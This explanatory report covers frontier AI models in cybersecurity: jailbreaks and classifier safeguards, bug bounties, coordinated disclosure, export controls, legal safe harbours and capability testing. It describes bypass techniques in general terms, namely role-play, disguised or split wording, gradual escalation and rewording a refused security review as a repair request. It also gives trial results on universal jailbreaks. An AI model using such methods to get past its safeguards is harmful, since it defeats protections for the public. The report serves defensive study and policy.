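# Defensive security research on frontier AI models, and what happens when its findings are read as offensive capability

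## What security teams look for in an AI model

Security teams use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to find and repair flaws in software. They also test whether someone can get a model to help with an attack that its developer meant to prevent. The same exchange with a model can count as either kind of work. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability reporting, describes a paper that the US company Anthropic showed her about its model Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon gave the model insecure code. It refused to review the code's security but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Programmers routinely make such requests, yet in June 2026, after officials learned of the Amazon report, the US government put export controls on the model.

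### A flaw, an exploit and a repair

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. (Official definitions run wider: those that CERT/CC, a US centre that has taken in reports of software flaws since 1988, quotes from the government's standards institute also cover weak procedures and internal controls.)

Suppose an office print server stores each user's name in a slot 64 characters long, and the programmer forgot to add a check on the name's length. A 300-character name then overflows into the memory beside the slot, where the server keeps its record of who is an administrator. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, in this case a name whose extra characters overwrite the record and make a stranger the administrator.

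A proof of concept is an exploit written to show that a flaw is real. CERT/CC explains that some vulnerability reports include one, while others only warn of a problem. For the print server, it can be as simple as a script that sends the letter A 300 times and crashes the server on the tester's own machine. The crash shows that the name overran its slot. Turning that crash into control of the server may take much more skill.

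The repair is one line of code that rejects any name longer than 64 characters. To test it, the programmer sends the 300 letters again and checks that the server now returns an error, then sends an ordinary name and checks that it still works. The first check repeats the proof of concept, except that the programmer now wants it to fail. Anyone who asks for a proper test of a repair is therefore also asking for something that will trigger the flaw on every machine without the repair.

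If the flaw becomes public, it will probably get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, the catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability, and "a CVE" means a flaw with such a number. The number consists of a year and a serial number; PentesterLab's *CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)* gives the example of CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell. The number is useful when judging an AI model because a catalogued flaw has a public description, which may have been in the model's training data. Finding such a flaw again is therefore weaker evidence of skill than finding one that nobody had reported.

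### One result, three descriptions

Suppose a tester gives the print server's code to an AI model and asks it to look for security problems. The model declines. The tester then asks it to repair the code, and the model returns a corrected file with the length check added. On request, it also writes a script that sends a 300-character name to confirm the repair.

The tester could report a flaw in the model's safeguards to its developer, since a change of wording produced what the model had just withheld. The tester could also report a flaw in the print server to its maintainers, who would hardly care which tool had found it. Or the tester could present the exchange as evidence of the model's skill at spotting a missing length check and writing code that triggers the fault. Developers and governments can't patch a skill, so they respond by deciding who may use the model and under what protection.

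All of these descriptions are true, but the transcript alone does not show how much any of them matters. A barrier failed, but it may not have been protecting anything dangerous. The server's flaw is real but perhaps trivial. A missing length check is about as easy as such flaws get, and the result is weak evidence of skill until someone tries older models and ordinary scanning tools on the same code.

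Developers' own safety policies assess a model's capability separately from its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, describes the process in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company first sets capability thresholds, then assesses whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards where the model could enable serious harm without them. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, "critical", is a capability threshold of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level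 for its upcoming model Astra, an assessment that did not depend on anyone getting past Astra's safeguards.

Anthropic's models show why it matters to separate finding a bypass from assessing what it gives the user. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has fewer. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could in principle give any user the capability of Mythos 5, but the term "bypass" also covers cases where the user gets only something that a much weaker model could produce just as well.

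### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers combine several because each sometimes fails. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, limit who has access, and check past use for signs of abuse. They also run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

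*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built two classifiers to guard a model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote in plain language what to allow and what to forbid, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it, estimating at every word or part of a word whether the full answer will be harmful and cutting it off if the estimate passes a threshold. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026)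 reports a design that needs less computing. It judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that need more computing, and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Those figures look close to zero, but they are averages over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. The refusal rate could still be high among programmers who do. Anthropic expected this with Fable 5, and set the cybersecurity classifiers to block a wide band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

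A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The user may set up a role-play, disguise the wording, or move gradually from innocent questions to a forbidden one. Kumari's *Explained* relays Microsoft's advice to judge the severity of such an incident by its consequences rather than by the technique. The usual classification partly does this by distinguishing narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a single behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of blocked tasks.

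The threshold for "universal" varies. Sharma and colleagues require a method that works reliably on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information, so that the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. They had novices in mind, who need help at many steps of a long process and cannot check the answers. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A method that succeeded on eight requests in ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold, but whether it met Sharma and colleagues' older one would depend on how detailed the answers were.

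At the other end of the range is what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, which gets a request past the safety margin without reaching anything the company considers dangerous. This category is open to dispute because the developer both sets the margin and grades the finding. Shortly after Fable 5 was released, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

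### Why a jailbreak resists repair

The print server needed only a one-line fix, because a program can measure length and so catch every overlong name. A model that answers a forbidden request has no faulty line to correct. Its behaviour comes from training and is spread over billions of numerical parameters, as HiddenLayer's *Why Traditional Cybersecurity Won't Fix AI* points out. (HiddenLayer sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in the contrast, but it is right on this point.) A classifier is a trained model too, and can't measure harmful intent the way a program counts characters. Passing a test also proves less than it does for the server, because a model's answers vary and a prompt that fails once may work on another try.

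Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes from a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt. A developer can add a rule to block a prompt that got through, but some other prompt will then defeat the enlarged set. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of what a system with finitely many rules can prove. NIST announced it on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.

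The proof establishes that such a prompt exists, but gives no method for finding one and no estimate of what the search would cost. Vassilev's practical advice is to keep searching for weaknesses and updating the guardrails until an attack costs more than attackers can afford. That cost varies enormously between models. Using a basic set of publicly documented techniques, FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost there above $14,200. However, a jailbreak may exist even if a search doesn't find it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

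A developer could permanently close the bypass in the print-server example by making the model refuse every request to repair insecure code, but the model would then be useless for secure programming. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of test prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, measures this kind of trade-off by pairing each harmful prompt with a benign one. It gives every model one score for harmful answers and another for refusals of harmless requests. Moussouris argued in the Luta Security post that the prompts in the Amazon finding had worked because they were defensive requests, so any attempt at a fix would only make the model worse at defence.

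Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They say Google holds that such fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Part of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless coding requests more often than before, which supports Moussouris on the side effects of a block, though not on whether one was possible. Blocking one technique also leaves other wordings to be found.

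### Where attack and defence part

Dual use means useful to both attackers and defenders. In software, much of the overlap is in the first steps. A defender protecting a print server reads the code, notices a missing length check, works out which input would reach it, and confirms the guess with a 300-character name. An attacker trying to take over the server does the same. The defender then writes the check, tests it and gets it installed on every affected machine, while the attacker has to turn the crash into control of the server, evade any other protections, move to other machines, and steal or destroy something.

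Ten days after the order against Fable 5, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would transform both offence and defence, and urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*).

In a July 2026 account of Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, roughly by how far along the attacker's path they lie:

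- Prohibited use covers ransomware, other malware, the theft of data and the evasion of defences.
- High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and breaking into systems to test them. Security professionals do both as part of their jobs, but the classifiers should block them until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
- Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests, though the safety margin still catches a large share.
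- Benign use includes debugging and the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities.

The short exchange about the print server involves three of the four. The repair is benign, finding the missing check is low-risk, and the script that triggers the fault is closer to writing an exploit.

A security patch can help attackers too, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Anthropic cites exploits built from security patches and public reports as its reason for blocking automated exploit writing. People who report vulnerabilities have long faced the same problem. Some withhold the proof of concept until a fix is in place, which is one form of what CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls limited disclosure. Whether a penetration test is legitimate or criminal depends on who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier that sees only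 the text of a request has little evidence of either.

Vulnerability finding is the most awkward capability to restrict. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find only the flaws that other widely available models would also find. But a user who submits code for review usually does not know what is wrong with it, so the request looks the same whether the code is missing a length check or contains a flaw that only a few experts in the world could spot. The limit also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

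## Before 2025: disclosure rules, export controls and protection for researchers

Someone who finds the missing length check in the print server has to decide whom to tell. Posting about it publicly would alert attackers as well as administrators before a fix exists. Telling only the maintainer avoids that, but the maintainer may ignore the report for years while other people find the same flaw. The software industry addresses this with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after they have had time to fix it.

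### From report to publication

Two voluntary standards from ISO, the international standards body, set out how a vendor (whoever supplies the product) should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers how the vendor receives reports and how it tells users about the repair. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, *Information technology*, 2019) covers the work in between. Moussouris co-wrote both standards.

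BSI, the British standards body, divides the process into six stages: preparation, receipt, verification, development of the repair, release and follow-up. For the print server, preparation means that the maintainer publishes an address for reports and a policy on what outsiders may test. The finder writes to that address and describes the flaw, perhaps attaching the script that sends 300 letters. The maintainer runs the script on a test machine to confirm the crash. Confirmation can take up much of a vendor's time, because many reports are invalid. According to The Record, the platform through which US federal agencies take reports received 7,058 submissions in 2023. Only 1,094 were valid, and agencies repaired 872 vulnerabilities.

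Once the fix is ready, the maintainer and the finder agree on a release date. On that date the maintainer releases the new version with a notice of what was wrong, and the finder may publish the details. The maintainer then watches for failed updates and ways around the fix. If the maintainer does nothing, the finder can still publish when an agreed period runs out, so disclosure doesn't depend on the maintainer's goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days.

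Shared code makes disclosure harder. If forty printer makers had copied the server's code, the finder would have to reach all of them, and the first to release a fix would reveal the flaw in the other thirty-nine makers' printers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report to the makers and arrange a common date for releasing fixes.

Many vendors also run a bug bounty, which pays finders for valid reports. Moussouris created Microsoft's first bounty and the Pentagon's. A bounty's scope lists the systems and kinds of flaw it covers. A finder who reports something outside that scope may get nothing.

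Governments also look for flaws, and they have a reason to keep them secret, since an intelligence agency can use an unrepaired flaw to get into other people's computers. US officials weigh that use against the benefit of a repair in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports that 39 vulnerabilities were disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them were reconsidered from earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them secret at first. ODNI does not know how many of the 39 flaws the vendors repaired.

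These were the first such figures made public, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Congress receives the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, and the number they kept out of it, in a classified report, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were most of what the government held or a small part.

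### Encryption and intrusion software

Coordinated disclosure only works if the finder may send the details to whoever can repair the flaw, often in another country. Export law has threatened to prevent that, and it had already weakened security products in the 1990s. The United States then treated strong encryption as a munition. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris recalls that browsers and web services shipped weak ciphers as a result, which made stealing data easy. (One way to weaken a cipher is to shorten its key. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try.)

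Her account takes up a few sentences of a post opposing later controls, and she gives no figures for the damage. The mechanism is still plausible, because the restriction applied to the companies that protected the data, while an eavesdropper needed no licence. The rules had loosened by 2015, when most encryption products qualified for a licensing exception, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). That document was a draft of a new export control from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

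The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, which each member then writes into its own law. In December 2013 the members added items connected with "intrusion software". The definition covered software made "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools,' or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'". The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it ran instructions from outside.

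Antivirus products count as monitoring tools. Protective countermeasures include randomising memory addresses, which makes it harder for an exploit to find what it is meant to overwrite. The script that only crashes the print server would probably fall outside the definition. A proof of concept that gets past randomised memory and takes control of the server would fall within it, as would a lot of spyware. The definition did not depend on who had written the software or why.

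Wassenaar controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana pointed out, the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its draft that the term included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", and it proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would normally refuse a licence for products with "zero-day" exploit capabilities, which target flaws the vendor does not yet know about.

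Suppose an engineer in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's print server and privately explains to the company how an attacker could exploit it. On a plain reading of the draft, she is exporting technology and needs a licence. Export controls do not apply to published information, so she could legally post the same explanation online without a licence, even though that would be reckless.

The same problem affected incident response, the work of containing an attack that is under way, where there is less time to spare. A bank that finds unfamiliar malware may want to explain to specialists abroad, within hours, how it gets in, and that explanation could also count as technology for developing intrusion software. Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls, writes that the original wording would have required licences for such sharing.

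Privacy International, however, argued in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. EFF (2015), an American digital rights group, blamed the US draft more than Wassenaar, since Britain had implemented the same list without affecting vulnerability reporting. The bureau received almost 300 comments, many warning that the draft could cripple legitimate research. It dropped the draft, and in 2016 and 2017 the US government went back to Wassenaar to change its text. Even if Privacy International was right about the scope, a rule that specialists read in opposite ways would have deterred cautious researchers.

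The members' changes, published in December 2017, narrowed the control on hardware and software to "command and control" tools. They also exempted basic software updates and technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. DLA Piper (2021), another law firm, quotes the new definition of disclosure, which covers reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation" in order to resolve it. Because the exemption depends on the recipient, it covers a report to the print server's maintainer or to CERT/CC, but not the sale of the same report to a broker.

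The US version took effect on 7 March 2022, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than eight years after the original decision. The 2015 draft never came into force, so the delays that Moussouris feared never happened in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) combined the new rule with a general permission, License Exception ACE, to export the controlled items to most destinations. The permission does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's authorisation.

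Some defensive work still needs an export licence. The Wassenaar exemption covers technology for developing intrusion software, and License Exception ACE has no general exclusion for disclosure or incident response when the recipient is the government of a restricted country (Mayer Brown, 2022). A US company might have to apply for a licence and wait before sending a finished testing tool to such a government's incident response team.

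There was a serious case for having some export controls. The Commerce Department presented the 2021 rule as a measure against the surveillance of private citizens and other malicious activity. A government that wants to read dissidents' messages can buy the tools from a company abroad, and a licence requirement gives the exporter's own government a chance to stop the sale. The narrower rule also seemed likely to affect few exports. In existing product categories, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 980 shipments worth about $39 million in 2020, of which 120, worth less than $1.9 million, would have needed a licence. It had no such count for the new categories and had to estimate.

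Moussouris concluded from both episodes that over-controlling dual-use technology weakens only one's own side, and she applied that lesson to the Fable 5 order in June 2026. The Wassenaar case supports her view that careless wording does harm. It is weaker evidence against control itself, because the renegotiation she took part in left a narrower control in place.

### Protection for good-faith research

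A researcher who needs no export licence can still face prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and someone who tests a stranger's print server without permission may well violate the Act. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. It defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer.

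The department added that breaching a website's terms of service, for example by embellishing a dating profile, is not enough for a criminal charge. Researchers who look for flaws in order to extort money from the owner get no protection by calling it research.

The policy binds only the department's own prosecutors. It does not affect civil liability, as an analysis on the legal site JD Supra points out, so a company can still sue under the same act. Longpre and colleagues mention a further risk from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows lawsuits against people who bypass the technical protection of copyrighted works. The department can also revise its policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law, and the 2022 policy replaced one from 2014.

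Companies can close part of the gap with a safe harbour, a public promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, offers them standard safe-harbour text and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. IBM (2025) adopted the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research almost word for word, but added itself to the list of those the research must not harm.

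### Extending the protection to AI

These protections were designed for people who break into computers. Someone who jailbreaks an AI model usually has an account and types prompts into the normal interface, so it is far from clear that they access anything without authorisation. They do, however, break the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers in AI, security and law, reported in March 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in AI models, including jailbreaks.

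The companies meant these terms to deter misuse, but could also use them to close a researcher's account without giving a reason. The group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case the group describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. The group's evidence on how much research the terms deterred comes from informal discussions among colleagues, and the group acknowledges that it leaves out people who gave up before starting.

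"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy, would treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and would waive any terms that forbade it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for the agreed period and stay away from other people's data. The company could no longer be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

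An attacker could claim to be a researcher. This matters little for the legal promise, because people invoke it afterwards and have to show that they followed the rules. Protecting researchers' accounts from being blocked is harder, because a company has to decide while the prompts are arriving, with little but their text to go on. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofits would vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies unwilling to hand over that decision could instead run an appeals process with published criteria.

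OpenAI, Google and Meta already had bug bounties in early 2024, but the safe harbours that developers offered were mostly limited to traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. A researcher could safely report a way to read another customer's chats, but getting past the model's safeguards broke the rules. Bounties have since begun to cover safeguards too, including the one Anthropic offered for Fable 5 in 2026.

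Progress on safe harbours has been slower. OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its own safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, put the idea to US policymakers in June 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Eight months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

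In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims. These commitments come close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement contains no promise about suspended accounts, and it names no adopters, although it lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers. The terms apply only to systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a company that builds a product on another developer's model presumably can't authorise anyone to jailbreak that model.

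HackerOne had earlier pressed the Justice Department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's 2022 policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy's definition covers only security flaws, and a model that gives dangerous advice may not have a security flaw in the usual sense.

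The largest developers still tightly controlled outside testing in early 2026. OpenAI selected testers through applications and commissioned their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year, as CyberScoop reported. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing. It limited them to the steps "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability existed and told them not to reveal it to the public or any third party without notice, so a researcher who took a covered finding to a government agency without telling Anthropic would have broken the policy.

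## 2025 to early June 2026: how frontier models are tested, and how the stakes rose

Developers and the outside testers they give access to run two broad kinds of test on frontier models. A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how hard those safeguards are to bypass. The two are easy to confuse because either can produce a transcript of a model helping with an attack.

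### Measuring what a model can do

A capability test runs with the safeguards off, since a refusal would hide the skill the tester wants to measure. For the print server, the tester puts the code on a machine without internet access, asks the model to find a flaw and exploit it, and checks whether the exploit works. The score estimates what an attacker could get from the model if every safeguard failed, but not how likely they are to fail. The estimate can easily be too low, because a tester with better tools or more patience might have got more out of the same model.

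Many of these tests use known flaws, so the tester can run every model on the same tasks and score the results automatically. But a model's training data may include descriptions of those flaws. Testers can reduce this risk by using only recent flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that used 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency), all of which came to light after the models' training data ended. A tester can also plant a flaw, for example by deleting the length check from a print server. That flaw can't have appeared in the training data, but it may be easier to spot than one that developed over years of changes by different programmers.

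Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a model that finds an unreported flaw can't be recalling it from memory. But nobody knows how many flaws the code contained, so testers can't tell how many the model missed. Known flaws also matter because attackers use them against machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to known flaws.

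Testers can measure how much capability an attacker would gain from a model only by comparing it with what the attacker could already use. Suppose a new model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards off and 35 when someone jailbreaks it, while a model that anyone can download solves 33. The 35 might look alarming alone, but the jailbreak's capability gain is only about two tasks. The gain could be larger if the two models solve different tasks, so a careful tester compares them task by task. The 60 would matter if the safeguards were gone entirely.

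### Measuring whether the safeguards hold

Testers run safeguard tests on the model more or less as customers get it. They try a fixed list of forbidden requests and record how many a single method gets the model to answer and how long the method took to find. A method that took 200 hours to find and works on one request in ten is a very different finding from one that took an afternoon and works on nine in ten, though both are jailbreaks. These figures don't measure whether the answers were useful.

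The trial behind the first constitutional classifiers used both measures. Sharma and colleagues set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer them all. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that the model would have given without safeguards. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and nobody got all ten answers. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. The team traced one apparent success to a programming error that an attacker could also have exploited. It let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer.

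The prototype owed some of this robustness to refusing too many harmless questions. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did. Anthropic judged one of their four methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid out $55,000.

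Two things made the classifiers easier to beat in the demonstration than in a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate users who kept setting them off, as it otherwise could have. But only people who passed all eight levels could win prizes, so someone with a good method for five of them had little reason to explain it.

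Bounties bring in people with ideas that the developer's staff would not have had, but what those people look for depends on what the developer pays for, and a bounty that turns up few flaws may only mean that the best attackers were busy elsewhere. Anthropic's next bounty, which ran until 18 May 2025, was invite-only so that the company could give participants timely feedback, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). A successor for Claude Opus 4 was also invite-only.

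Further attacks on the older classifiers exposed a structural weakness. Separate classifiers checked the request and the answer, so an attacker could split or disguise harmful content until neither looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) describes three successive replacements, all of which evaluate the request and answer together. The final version first screens every exchange with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. The table gives the results of the trials. A "high-risk finding" is a method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

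| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Computing, relative to older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

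The last row depends on a single finding, which took 30 hours to discover. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they hardly are when one person tries a hundred variations on an idea. The team also changed the questions and the payments during the series. The final system is probably harder to break than the first, but the trial doesn't show by how much. The evidence for the reduction in computing is much stronger.

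Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So hours of testing without a universal jailbreak show only how a system held up against one group of attackers, and a better-equipped group may still find one.

Bypassing the classifiers can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, of which it normally answered 74.2% correctly. Two methods of disguising the exchange lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore be left with a considerably weaker model. But the size of the drop varied so much that the team expected attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

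All of these trials concerned weapons of mass destruction, where high-school chemistry is comparatively easy to distinguish from the purification of restricted chemicals. The boundary is less clear in cybersecurity. Testers often probe it with paired requests, which ask for the same help in different words, like the requests to review and then repair the print server's code. If the model refuses one and grants the other, its safeguards are reacting to the wording.

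Paired requests are quick, cheap and easy to repeat, but a tester can't tell from them alone which of the two responses was the mistake. The model may have been wrong to repair the code or wrong to refuse to review it. To decide, the tester has to look at what the answer contained and give the same code to a weaker model.

### Government testers inside the companies

Two government bodies have tested safeguards with far better access than a bounty gives. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. Their voluntary work with Anthropic started with consultations and grew into continuing tests of systems at various stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).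 eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers also received non-public configurations, early safeguards and classifier data. Classifier data presumably lets a tester see how narrowly a prompt failed and use that to refine the next attempt, while a member of the public learns only whether the prompt got through.

Both bodies did similar work with OpenAI. The AI Security Institute said the work was meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. The testers worked directly with the companies to find and fix weaknesses, and the findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences, as eWeek reports. This is close to coordinated disclosure, with a government as the finder. But the companies chose to take part and published their own accounts of the work in September 2025, so outsiders have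 little way of knowing which weaknesses the testers found but the companies did not fix.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Anthropic still described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That month Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, spoke to security specialists in San Francisco. He had a reputation as a sceptic, and in 2019 had thought OpenAI unreasonable for suggesting its model GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release. According to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*, he showed how he had used Anthropic's AI to find and exploit a critical flaw in Ghost, a web-publishing program, and demonstrated another in the Linux operating system. He had never found a flaw in either before. Two days later he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet."

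A stage demonstration is usually weak evidence because the speaker picks the successes, but this one offered a rough comparison of what the same expert had found with and without the model. Anthropic published more systematic results on 7 April, when it announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview.

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on the same tests as its predecessors. One test involved turning flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash a model could cause in each, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program's execution). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

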